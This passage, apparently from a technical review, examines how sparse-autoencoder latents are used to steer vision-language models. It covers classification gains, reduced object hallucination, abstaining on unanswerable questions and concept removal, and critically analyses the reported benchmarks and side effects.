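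But much of the gain probably comes from the neighbours. VS2++ gets 50 extra images, chosen by a different and very capable encoder, and on those two datasets the version without an SAE did about as well. The SAE made a clear difference only on CUB-200, where the version without it fell below unsteered CLIP. Another useful comparison would be to give each test image its neighbours' most common label, without steering.

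Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried to train better latents. They added a loss term that pulls each image's latent activations towards the average for its class, which requires labels during training but not afterwards. This raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.52% to 70.64%. In the other five combinations of dataset and encoder, it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

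### When amplification does harm

The shared SAE lowered accuracy on four of the nine datasets, with losses of about 6 points on both Aircraft and SUN. Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction, which they measure as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU}(h)=\frac{\lVert e(h)\rVert^2}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

Here $e(h)$ is the reconstruction error and $\mu$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. For the shared SAE, FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 on CUB-200, the only one of the three datasets where steering did harm.

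They use FVU, the fraction of variance the SAE leaves unexplained, to decide when to steer. If an image's FVU is above a threshold, the model uses the unedited token. This needs no labels, because FVU depends only on the SAE's reconstruction error. The thresholds are based on the distribution of FVU across the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images. They left out CUB-200, although the SAE was also trained on it, so the threshold benefits from knowledge of where the SAE works well.

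The table shows the shared SAE's results with the threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Dataset | No steering | Always steering | Steering below the threshold | Images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.63 | 100% |
| CUB-200 | 51.76 | 48.81 | 51.79 | 0.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 59.73 | 58.65 | 98.63% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.09% |
| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.89% |
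| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.72% |
| Caltech101 | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.82% |
| SUN | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 6.97% |
| EuroSAT | 31.61 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.52% |

The rule prevents the large losses on CUB-200, Aircraft and SUN, mostly by turning steering off almost completely. It also loses most of the gain on Caltech101 and all of it on Food101, so steering doesn't always do harm when reconstruction is poor.

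The Tiny-ImageNet figures seem to contain an error. At a looser threshold, the 99.5th percentile, the rule steers 99.34% of the images and accuracy is 58.64%, 1.09 points lower than when it steers every image. But leaving 0.66% of the images unsteered can't lower accuracy by more than 0.66 points. The two results probably come from different runs or settings.

EuroSAT is the clearest case where the rule fails. At the strictest threshold, the 90th percentile, the rule steers the 54% of images that the SAE reconstructs best, and accuracy falls to 30.39%, lower than with no steering or with steering on every image. If the figures are comparable, steering harmed the well-reconstructed images and slightly helped the others. A low FVU shows that the active latents describe the token accurately, but they may still be irrelevant to the classes.

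Even with a good SAE, steering several layers works less well than steering only the last. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, VS2 raised accuracy from 63.96% to 68.08% when Chatzoudis and colleagues applied it only to the last layer. Steering the last two layers reduced this to 65.72%, and steering the last three reduced it to 59.36%, below the unsteered model. Each edit changes the input to the next layer, so the later SAEs probably receive tokens unlike those they were trained on.

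## Reducing hallucinated objects and unsupported answers

CLIP can only pick a wrong label from a list, but a LLaVA-style model can describe an object that isn't in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. In one example from *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of a table with a cake, fruit, cookies and crackers, and included a fork that wasn't there.

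Lyu and colleagues found a fork latent active in the image encoder, so the hallucinated fork didn't come only from the language model's associations. After they suppressed the latent, LLaVA left out the fork and answered "no" to a direct question about it. This doesn't show that the edited model recognizes objects more accurately, because suppressing the latent would probably make the model answer "no" about a real fork too.

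### How the tests score an answer

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists of yes-or-no questions about 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" The photograph of the table with the cake has no fork, so "yes" is a false positive. The three subsets share the same questions about present objects but differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random subset uses any absent object, the popular subset uses common ones, and the adversarial subset uses objects that often appear with those in the photograph, such as a fork with a cake.

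The usual scores are accuracy and F1. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them about objects that are present. It says "yes" to 45 of the 50 present objects and to 10 of the 50 absent ones. Accuracy is 85%, and F1, which counts both false positives and misses against the correct "yes" answers, is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 45}{2\times 45+10+5}\approx 0.857.$$

When half the questions concern present objects, one can work backwards from accuracy $A$ and $F_1$ to the share of present objects that get a "yes", $r$, and the share of absent objects that get one, $f$:

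$$r=\frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1},\qquad f=r+1-2A.$$

If a model sees better, $f$ falls while $r$ stays high. If it merely says "no" more often, both fall.

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) tests free descriptions instead. Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, define its two scores as

$$\text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}.$$

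If one caption mentions a table, a cake and a nonexistent fork, and another correctly mentions a dog and a ball, CHAIR_S is 1/2 and CHAIR_I is 1/5. Lower scores are better, but neither metric penalises omissions, so a model can improve its scores by mentioning fewer objects.

### Contrasting an image with a noisy copy

Lyu and colleagues' method, Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS), edits the image encoder. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on ImageNet features from each model's encoder, using Pach and colleagues' expansion factor and limit of 20 active latents. They then recorded the 20 most active latents for each COCO image.

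Ten of about 65,000 latents were in the top 20 for every image. These ten respond to general textures or areas of colour, and their activations range from 10 to 80, while most of the top 40 latents stay between 5 and 15. The others in the top 20 vary by image and respond to things such as cats or grass.

To see how each kind reacts to a disturbed image, Lyu and colleagues added noise and measured how many of the top $K$ latents changed:

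$$\Delta_K=1-\frac{\text{latents in the top } K \text{ of both images}}{K}.$$

If 15 of the top 20 remain, $\Delta_K$ is 0.25. Noise changed the image-specific latents much more than the always-on ones, and LLaVA-1.5 made more errors on POPE as the noise increased. In one picture of a camera, the camera latent fell from 10.6 under light noise to 0.8 under the heaviest. LLaVA's description changed from a black Konica Minolta with a large lens to a close-up of a lens, and finally to a colourful patterned object. But the latent doesn't explain every error, since LLaVA called the camera a Nikon when the latent was still at 10.0.

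Lyu and colleagues then set each kind of latent to zero and reran the random POPE subset. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Latents set to zero | Accuracy | F1 | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63 | 84.99 | 87.0 | 17.8 |
| Always-on | 84.68 | 85.08 | 87.4 | 18.0 |
| Image-specific | 63.08 | 57.36 | 49.7 | 23.5 |
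| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.31 | 84.65 | 86.5 | 17.9 |

They conclude that image-specific latents are the main drivers of hallucination. However, the last two columns suggest that removing what the encoder recorded about an image mostly makes the model miss objects. Without the image-specific latents, LLaVA missed half of the objects that were present, while its false "yes" answers rose by only about six points. Random latents are again a weak control, since most of them are probably inactive.

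CNS uses the noisy copy to decide which latents to raise. If $z(v)$ holds the latent activations for the clean image and $z(v')$ those for the noisy one, the edited activations are

$$\tilde z=z(v)+\lambda\,[\,z(v)-z(v')\,],$$

except that the always-on latents keep their original values. The best strength was $\lambda=1$. A latent at 8 on the clean image and 3 on the noisy one then rises to 13. A latent that is inactive on the clean image but reaches 4 on the noisy one goes to −4. Unlike VS2, CNS favours the latents that noise weakens. No one has to choose a concept, and the language model receives the decoded result in place of the original tokens.

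As with VS2, the SAE may not be essential, since a similar edit could add the difference between the clean and noisy tokens directly. *SHIELD* (2025) makes a related edit without an SAE, using noise inputs to estimate which common objects the encoder represents wrongly and subtracting that estimate from the image's tokens. Testing CNS with and without the SAE would show what the latents contribute beyond letting the edit skip the always-on ones. Skipping those lowered CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 only modestly, from 52.4 to 51.2.

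### What the contrast gains

Lyu and colleagues tested five models. The table shows each score without and with CNS, in per cent.

| Model | POPE accuracy, adversarial | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.87 → 79.16 | 55.1 → 51.2 | 16.4 → 14.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.12 → 78.34 | 50.4 → 47.6 | 14.7 → 13.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 74.17 → 77.62 | 57.4 → 52.2 | 17.6 → 15.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.53 → 85.86 | 52.1 → 48.7 | 16.7 → 14.2 |
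| LLaVA-NeXT | 79.37 → 82.57 | 30.2 → 29.2 | 10.9 → 9.6 |

POPE accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and subset. For LLaVA-1.5, this wasn't a matter of saying "no" more often:

| POPE subset | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.0 → 88.8 | 17.8 → 13.3 |
| Popular | 87.0 → 90.7 | 24.3 → 21.3 |
| Adversarial | 86.9 → 91.9 | 35.2 → 33.6 |

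The model recognised more of the objects that were present and invented fewer absent ones. On the adversarial subset, most of the gain came from recognising present objects. The middle column should hardly vary between subsets, because the questions in each cover the same present objects. It ranges from 88.8% to 91.9%, so chance or different settings probably moved the results by a point or two.

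CNS also improved results on AMBER, another test of descriptions. The share of responses containing a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 34.7%, and the share of real objects in the picture that were described rose from 51.0% to 52.4%. Scores also rose slightly on four general benchmarks, including VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs (50.00% to 50.92%). Gains on HallusionBench, which tests visual illusions and misleading questions, were under one point.

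The baseline makes these improvements look better than they are. Lyu and colleagues had the models sample each word at random according to its probability, which adds errors that greedy decoding avoids by always taking the most probable word. Averaged over the three POPE subsets, CNS raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 81.86 to 84.99. Hua and colleagues also measured 84.99 for the unedited model with greedy decoding. The two test set-ups may differ in other ways, but switching off random sampling seems to raise F1 about as much as CNS did. CNS might still help a model that decodes greedily, so a user would need to compare greedy decoding with and without it.

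How CNS compares with other methods depends on the test. Like CNS, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares a clean and a noisy image, but it does so using the language model's output word probabilities. VCD barely changed LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy, so CNS was about three points better. The CHAIR results do not support Lyu and colleagues' claim that CNS consistently beats existing decoding methods. CNS alone had a CHAIR_S of 51.2, worse than the 51.0 for HALC, a decoding method that uses an extra expert model, and the 49.6 for VAR, which redirects the language model's attention. Adding CNS to VAR lowered the score to 48.2. Combining them is practical because CNS runs before the language model starts writing. CNS added 14% to the response time, while VCD doubled it.

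### Two fixed latents inside the language model

SAVE and SSL use SAEs trained on the language model's residual stream, where image and text tokens pass through the same layers. Both look for a latent that distinguishes correct statements from hallucinated ones, regardless of the object described.

To find it, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, asked LLaVA-1.6 10,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, half present and half absent. The supplement to *SAVE* explains that GPT-3.5 supplied the absent objects by naming things likely to appear in each scene. For every latent, Park and colleagues then computed

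$$s_j=f_j^{\text{correct}}-f_j^{\text{hallucinated}},$$

where each $f_j$ is the share of answers of that type on which the latent is active. A latent that is active on 80% of correct answers and 20% of hallucinated ones scores 0.6. They picked the latent with the highest score and added a multiple of its decoder vector. The even split of questions matters, because a latent that only favoured "no" would be active on correct answers about absent objects and wrong answers about present ones, and would score about zero if the two kinds of error were equally common.

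Steering with that latent lowered LLaVA-1.6's CHAIR_S from 31.2 to 21.4. Steering with five random latents gave an average score of 31.0, and steering with the latent most associated with hallucination raised the score to 38.0. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction used and not just on disturbing the model.

In SSL (Steering LVLMs via SAE Latent Directions), Hua and colleagues looked for latents in captions instead. They took activations from layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B as the model wrote an object's name, using equal numbers of real and invented objects. With the same kind of score, they chose one "faithful" latent and one "hallucinatory" latent. Together, the two latents identified invented objects in held-out samples with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. SSL adds the faithful vector to the image tokens and subtracts the hallucinatory one from the words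 the model has already written. It scales each edit to a fraction $\gamma$ of the length of the token's vector.

| Method and model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVE, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2 → 21.4 | 7.9 → 5.4 | 85.90 → 86.37 |
| SAVE, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2 → 28.0 | 9.0 → 7.0 | 84.67 → 84.80 |
| SAVE, Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0 → 20.2 | 7.2 → 5.9 | 86.70 → 85.17 |
| SSL, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6 → 25.2 | 8.0 → 6.5 | 89.10 → 89.66 |
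| SSL, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4 → 41.1 | 14.2 → 12.0 | 84.99 → 85.44 |
| SSL, InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4 → 38.5 | 13.1 → 11.5 | 85.37 → 85.16 |

The POPE column shows adversarial accuracy for SAVE and average F1 for SSL. Both methods improved captions much more than answers to direct questions.

SAVE halved Qwen2-VL's CHAIR_S but reduced its CHAIR_I by less than a fifth. That can only happen if the steered captions mention fewer objects or if the invented objects are concentrated in fewer captions. On the adversarial questions, the accuracy and F1 imply that SAVE raised the share of "yes" answers from 84.7% to 90.3% for present objects and from 11.3% to 20.0% for absent ones. An edit that reduces invented objects in captions can therefore increase them in answers to direct questions, and CHAIR alone would not detect the increase.

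SSL has a different drawback. GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 10 on LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 varied questions about 24 images. With SSL, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rating rose slightly from 6.29 to 6.37, but its detail rating fell from 6.03 to 5.27. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rating fell from 5.33 to 4.72.

CHAIR can be misleading when edits are stronger. At $\gamma=1.5$, LLaVA-NeXT had a CHAIR_S of 2.56, which would suggest almost no hallucination, but its captions had shrunk to a third of their usual length. At $\gamma=0.6$, InstructBLIP had a CHAIR_S of 0.76, but its output had grown to nearly four times the normal length. Its CHAIR_I was 22.0, so the few objects it mentioned were often wrong. Hua and colleagues treat these scores as signs that the edit has disrupted the model.

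It's also surprising that SSL works on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, because the vectors come from a different network, and a direction in one network needn't mean anything in another. Hua and colleagues found that reversing the edit increased hallucinations in all three models, which suggests the directions carry over. Comparing them with random vectors of the same length would be a better test.

### Stronger baselines and newer models

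VCD is a weak baseline in these tests. It raised CHAIR_S on both LLaVA models in Park and colleagues' comparison (from 31.2 to 38.6 on LLaVA-1.6) and on all three models in Hua and colleagues'. It is more informative to compare against the strongest alternative on each model. SSL had the lowest CHAIR scores on all three models it was tested on. On LLaVA-1.5, it scored 41.1 against 44.0 for OPERA, a modified beam search, though the two were level on POPE.

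SAVE was clearly the best method on LLaVA-1.6. On LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a method that adjusts attention in the middle layers did better on CHAIR_S (21.4 against SAVE's 28.0) but worse on POPE's random and popular subsets and on MMHal-Bench, a set of open questions graded by a language model, so neither method is better overall. Methods without an SAE have also continued to improve. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) use orthogonal projection to isolate a direction for visual information and report about 19% less object hallucination than the best earlier methods.

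Gains on newer models are real but less certain. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and LLaVA-NeXT already hallucinated much less before any edit. CNS lowered LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIR_S by only one point, about the standard deviation across Hua and colleagues' repeated runs of the unedited model. SAVE lowered it by 6.2 points and SSL by 4.4. Qwen2-VL, released in 2024, is the newest model in these hallucination tests but is already several generations old. Park and colleagues didn't compare SAVE with other methods on it, so it is unclear whether a decoding method would have done as well.

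### Steering towards declining to answer

A model can also go wrong by answering a question when the image doesn't contain the answer. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) try to make LLaVA-1.6 decline such questions without also refusing answerable ones.

They built a set of multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" as one option. An answer was available for 5,000 questions but not for the other 20,000, which belonged to another image, asked about an absent object, rested on a false premise or lacked the correct option. They kept only the questions that the model handled correctly, so that the latents would reflect the model's behavior and not just the labels. They then used SAEs on the language model's residual stream to compare latent activations at the last prompt token, and chose three latents for declining to answer and three for committing to an answer.

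The edit adds the decoder vectors of the first three and subtracts those of the others on every prompt token, including the image tokens. A gate adjusts the strength to the input:

$$g(x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x)-\tau}{T}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u(x)$ is the average activation of the declining latents, $\tau$ is halfway between the average values of $u(x)$ on answerable and unanswerable questions, and $T$ is a quarter of the distance between those averages. A typical unanswerable question therefore gets 88% of the full edit, and a typical answerable one gets 12%.

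Hasanov and colleagues evaluated the method on two benchmarks. UNK-VQA has answerable and unanswerable questions, and its main score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two types. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model gets credit only if it answers the first and declines the second. In the table, P(True) means asking the model whether its own answer is correct and rejecting doubtful answers. Dense steering makes a similar edit with directions found without an SAE. All figures are percentages.

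| Method | UNK-VQA, answered correctly | UNK-VQA, declined correctly | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD, right option missing | MM-UPD, options don't fit question | MM-UPD, question doesn't fit image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Prompt to decline if unsure | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| P(True) | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
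| Dense steering | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No gained 17.1 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6.0 on answerable ones, or about one in six of the answers the model previously got right. This trade-off is better than P(True)'s but only slightly better than that of dense steering, which kept more of the right answers. Most of the gain evidently comes from intervening inside the model, whether or not the direction comes from an SAE.

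Steering made the model more cautious about answering but no better at interpreting images. After steering, it still answered fewer than a third of the answerable questions correctly.

On MM-UPD, Dr. No was the best of these methods only when the question didn't fit the image. Hasanov and colleagues write that it improves on the prompt in all three parts, but their results show the prompt ahead in the other two. When only the right option was missing, uncertainty measures did much better, and one based on the answer's probability reached 41.3%. In that case, the picture does support an answer, so the model has to notice that the answer isn't listed. A single pair of directions for "decline" and "commit" doesn't seem to cover every reason a question can lack an answer.

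### Choosing latents by the question

SAVE, SSL and Dr. No apply the same direction whatever the user asks, apart from Dr. No's gate. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronEye* that this is too blunt, because different questions need different evidence from the same picture. "Are all the players wearing black shirts?" depends on clothing, while a question about how far apart the players are depends on position. Amplifying one fixed latent can't favour clothing for the first question and position for the second.

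NeuronEye applies an SAE to the image tokens at layer 8 of the language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave each latent a short label based on the patches that most activate it, and Yan and colleagues grouped latents with similar labels into 64 clusters. A small trained network reads the question and selects the relevant clusters. For each cluster $c$, the method adds up its latents' activations on each patch $p$,

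$$a_p^{(c)}=\sum_{j\in c}z_{p,j},$$

and edits only the patches with the highest totals. If the clothing latents reach 3 and 2 on a player's shirt but 0.1 and 0 on the grass, the totals are 5 and 0.1, so the edit goes to the shirt. Another trained module adjusts the selected activations to the question before the SAE's decoder turns them back into vectors. At layer 20, a final step weakens the directions that dominate the image tokens, to keep the edit from drowning out weaker details.

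Yan and colleagues tested spatial reasoning and general questions, not hallucination. On CV-Bench, which covers counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, NeuronEye raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 78.5% to 81.6%, mostly through a 9.5-point gain on distance. SAVE and SSL scored 77.9% and 77.6% on the same model, slightly below the unedited model. These results support only the claim that latents chosen to reduce hallucination don't improve spatial reasoning. SAVE and SSL were not designed for spatial reasoning and, unlike NeuronEye, involve no training on questions.

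The ablations provide better evidence that the latents themselves help. Assigning them to clusters at random reduced CV-Bench accuracy to 78.6%, almost the unedited score, and using ordinary activations instead of SAE latents gave 79.4%. But neither ablation tests whether it helps to choose clusters separately for each question. Keeping the trained clusters and selecting the same ones for every question would test this directly.

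NeuronEye's gain of 8.3 points on BLINK's multi-view questions is less convincing. The unedited model, SAVE, SSL and several other methods all score exactly 55.6%, which suggests that the model may be giving nearly the same answer every time. NeuronEye reached 63.9% with only one combination of layer and cluster count, and the other settings Yan and colleagues tried scored between 55.6% and 57.8%.

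Choosing latents based on the question also has drawbacks. On LLaVA-1.6, accuracy rose by 12.1 points on spatial relations but fell by 8.3 points on counting. On medical images, which differ from the everyday photographs used to train the SAE, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1%. NeuronEye takes about 20% longer to run and uses 42% more peak memory.

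## What else an edit changes

NeuronEye lowered accuracy on counting and on medical images while raising it elsewhere. That trade might be acceptable for some purposes, but it is a bigger problem in concept removal, where the aim is to stop a model from mentioning one thing while it still describes everything else.

Side effects have four common causes. Attaching the SAE changes the model before anyone edits a latent. A latent rarely matches a concept exactly. A strong edit pushes tokens outside the range that the later layers were trained on. Editing every patch spreads a local concept across the whole image. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to measure each one separately.

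### Removing a concept with SAUCE

*SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) removed 60 concepts, one at a time, from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision. Half were concrete (objects and sports) and half were abstract (colours, emotions and materials). The paper calls this unlearning, although the models' weights stay the same.

Their SAE sits on the penultimate layer of the image encoder. In LLaVA-1.5 that is layer 22, counting from 0, where Pach and colleagues also placed theirs. To find the latents for a concept, Li and colleagues compared 200 photographs that show it with others that don't. If $\mu_i(D)$ is latent $i$'s mean activation on a set of images $D$, its score is

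$$S_i=\frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(D_c)}-\frac{\mu_i(D_{nc})}{\sum_j\mu_j(D_{nc})},$$

where $D_c$ has the concept and $D_{nc}$ lacks it. A latent that supplies 6% of all activation on bird photographs and 1% on the others scores 0.05. Li and colleagues multiplied the highest-scoring latents by −0.5 and passed on the SAE's full reconstruction.

SAUCE compares its method with others that retrain the model to forget. The two strongest of these were KL minimisation, which penalises changes in the model's other outputs, and preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer answers without the concept. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5. "Same domain" means, for example, other objects when the removed concept is an object. MME is a benchmark of general visual ability.

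| Method | Gone from description | Denied when asked | Same domain kept | Other domains kept | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete concepts* | | | | | |
| KL minimisation | 70.5 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| Preference optimisation | 74.6 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| SAUCE | 86.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| *Abstract concepts* | | | | | |
| KL minimisation | 59.4 | 64.1 | 77.6 | 85.9 | 82.0 |
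| Preference optimisation | 61.3 | 64.6 | 80.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| SAUCE | 83.1 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 85.2 |

Across both models, SAUCE's removal rates were about 18 points higher than the next best method's. It also kept the most concepts from the same domain. It had no advantage in general ability, since one of the retrained models scored slightly higher on MME in all four comparisons.

When a concept is removed, the model often substitutes a similar one. With "bird" removed, LLaVA described a bird on a branch as a large red and black cat on a surface. With "volleyball" removed, it described a player as standing on a tennis court with a tennis ball, and with "wooden" removed, it described a boat as made of plastic. These edits count as successes under the removal score because the target is gone, but each one replaces a true statement with a false one. That may be acceptable to someone who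 wants to hide a private detail, but probably not to someone who relies on the description.

Some of the concept may also remain after the edit. When Li and colleagues translated the questions into Chinese or compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, the rate of correct denials fell by about 5 points. Translation doesn't change the image tokens, so if it contributed to the drop, either the tokens still carried some trace of the concept or the model says "yes" more readily in Chinese.

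### The cost of attaching the SAE

If attaching the SAE causes a side effect, the same change should appear whichever latent the experimenter edits. One of Li and colleagues' examples fits this pattern. LLaVA's original description of the wooden boat mentions two benches, but after each of five separate edits, including the irrelevant ones for "bird", "volleyball" and "happy", it mentions a rope at that point instead.

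The averages also suggest that edits don't mainly damage neighbouring concepts. If they did, SAUCE would keep far fewer concepts from the same domain than from other domains, but the difference is only 0.7 to 3.1 points across the two models. Li and colleagues also found that removing several concepts at once hardly lowered general performance, with a decline of at most 5% for abstract concepts. Both results would follow if editing caused a fixed loss in performance, however many latents changed. But their main table has no row for the original model or for an unedited SAE, so the original model's own mistakes could explain part of the gap.

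Their SAE may be especially disruptive because they trained it only on the last image token, which they used to capture the image as a whole. In CLIP's encoder the summary token comes first, so the last token is presumably the patch in the bottom right corner. An SAE trained on that patch has to reconstruct all the others when it runs inside LLaVA.

Qin and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when an SAE is inserted without editing any features, using a published SAE on the CLS token at layer 11 of a ViT-B/32 encoder. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet, by 0.5 points on cat and dog breeds, and by 3.8 points on flowers. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed the larger loss on flowers. The SAE was trained on ImageNet, which has more than a hundred dog breeds and very few flowers, and this may explain the difference.

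The share of variance that an SAE explains is a poor guide to this loss, because accuracy depends on which directions the rest of the model uses, not on how much they vary. Suppose tokens vary in only two directions, with a variance of 9 for lighting and 1 for the difference between two bird species. An SAE that reproduces only the lighting explains 90% of the variance but removes all the information that distinguishes the species. An SAE that reproduces only the species difference explains 10% and leaves a bird classifier's accuracy unchanged.

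The average can also hide differences between tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that an SAE with about 30 active latents per token, applied to LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, left 11.5% of the variance unexplained over all tokens but only 2.8% over outlier tokens, which have unusually long vectors. Long vectors contribute a lot to the total variance, so 11.5% probably understates the error on an ordinary patch. The 11.5% also isn't directly comparable with the third of the variance that Pach and colleagues' SAE left unexplained, because that SAE reconstructed CLS tokens.

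*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measures a related loss that doesn't involve an SAE, which occurs when LLaVA's projector converts image tokens for the language model. Images with a larger loss got worse captions, and losses in the patches needed to answer a question lowered accuracy, which suggests that the location of the loss matters. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship between loss and accuracy, so the same amount of error can matter more in one model than in another.

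The damage also depends on which tokens pass through the SAE. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT. When they replaced only the image tokens with unedited reconstructions, accuracy on three sets of questions fell slightly. When they also replaced the text tokens, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They suspect this happened because the captions used to train the SAEs differed too much from the multiple-choice questions in the test.

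Moving an SAE to another model can be just as damaging. Li and colleagues used the SAE from LLaVA-1.5-7B in two other models while removing concrete concepts:

| Model | Gone from description | Same domain kept | Other domains kept | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.3 | 91.5 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 59.0 | 51.8 | 48.9 | 40.7 |

A latent can keep its label when moved between models but still be useless for steering. The SAE is still compatible with the 13-billion-parameter model because the image encoder is the same. But in LLaVA-1.6, which processes images with four times as many pixels, the SAE disrupted almost everything.

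In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, a classifier trained on SAE latents did slightly better than one trained on DINOv2's own vectors, both on ordinary ImageNet photographs (83.84% against 83.23%) and on pencil sketches of the same classes (63.38% against 62.18%). But it did much worse on artistic renditions, including paintings, cartoons and sculptures (66.31% against 75.15%). The experiment didn't put the SAE back into the encoder, but it suggests that good results on one style of image may not extend to another, so unusual images are worth checking separately.

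Running the same images with and without the unedited SAE measures the effect of its reconstruction error. Adding only the edit's change to each original token avoids this effect. A poor SAE can still give bad steering directions, so Chatzoudis and colleagues turn VS2 off for images with a large reconstruction error.

### Latents that don't match the concept

An edit can remove too much when one latent carries several concepts, and too little when a concept is spread across several latents. When Li and colleagues removed "green", LLaVA described the tree as yellow, as expected, but it also described the red-headed bird as brown and white. The latents for green may have carried information about colour more generally, although the SAE itself could also have changed the description.

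Joseph and colleagues had the opposite problem with written words and had to ablate 495 latents. Two well-known properties of SAEs make this kind of fragmentation likely.

In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. If $\theta$ is the broad latent's set and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$ are those of the narrow ones, then

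$$\theta\approx\bigcup_{j=1}^{r}\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j\cap\theta_l\approx\emptyset\ \text{ for } j\neq l.$$

A small SAE might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has separate latents for spaniels, terriers and poodles. In the larger SAE, zeroing the spaniel latent does not remove terriers, so an experimenter who wants to remove dogs has to find all the separate latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that this splitting gets worse as the SAE gets larger.

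Feature absorption is harder to notice. The SAE keeps a general latent, but it stops responding to some examples because a more specific latent has taken them over. A bird latent might be active on sparrows, gulls and owls but silent on flamingos, which have a latent of their own. In the notation above, if $C$ is the set of flamingo images, absorption means that

$$\mu(C\cap\theta_{\text{bird}}^{c})>0,$$

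where $\theta_{\text{bird}}^{c}$ is the set of inputs on which the bird latent is inactive and $\mu$ measures the size of a set.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the direction for birds is (1, 0) and the direction for what distinguishes flamingos from other birds is (0, 1), so that a flamingo token is (1, 1). With one latent for each direction, the SAE needs two active latents and a total activation of 2 to reconstruct the token. A single flamingo latent with the decoder vector (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it equally well with an activation of 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training tends to switch the bird latent off for flamingos.

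Zeroing the bird latent would therefore stop the model from recognizing sparrows as birds but leave flamingos unchanged. Multiplying it by −0.5, as SAUCE does, would not affect flamingos either. Zeroing the flamingo latent would remove the general bird direction along with the flamingo-specific one.

The top images include only pictures on which the latent is active, so they won't reveal which birds it misses. A better check is to collect photographs of each kind of bird and count how often the bird latent is inactive. If it is inactive on 60 of 200 flamingo photographs, the edit will miss at least 30% of them unless another latent covers those photographs. The experimenter should then report removal separately for each kind, because an average over all birds could hide a complete failure on flamingos. The experimenter should also report what happens to related things such as bats, feathers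 and nests.

### Edits that are too strong

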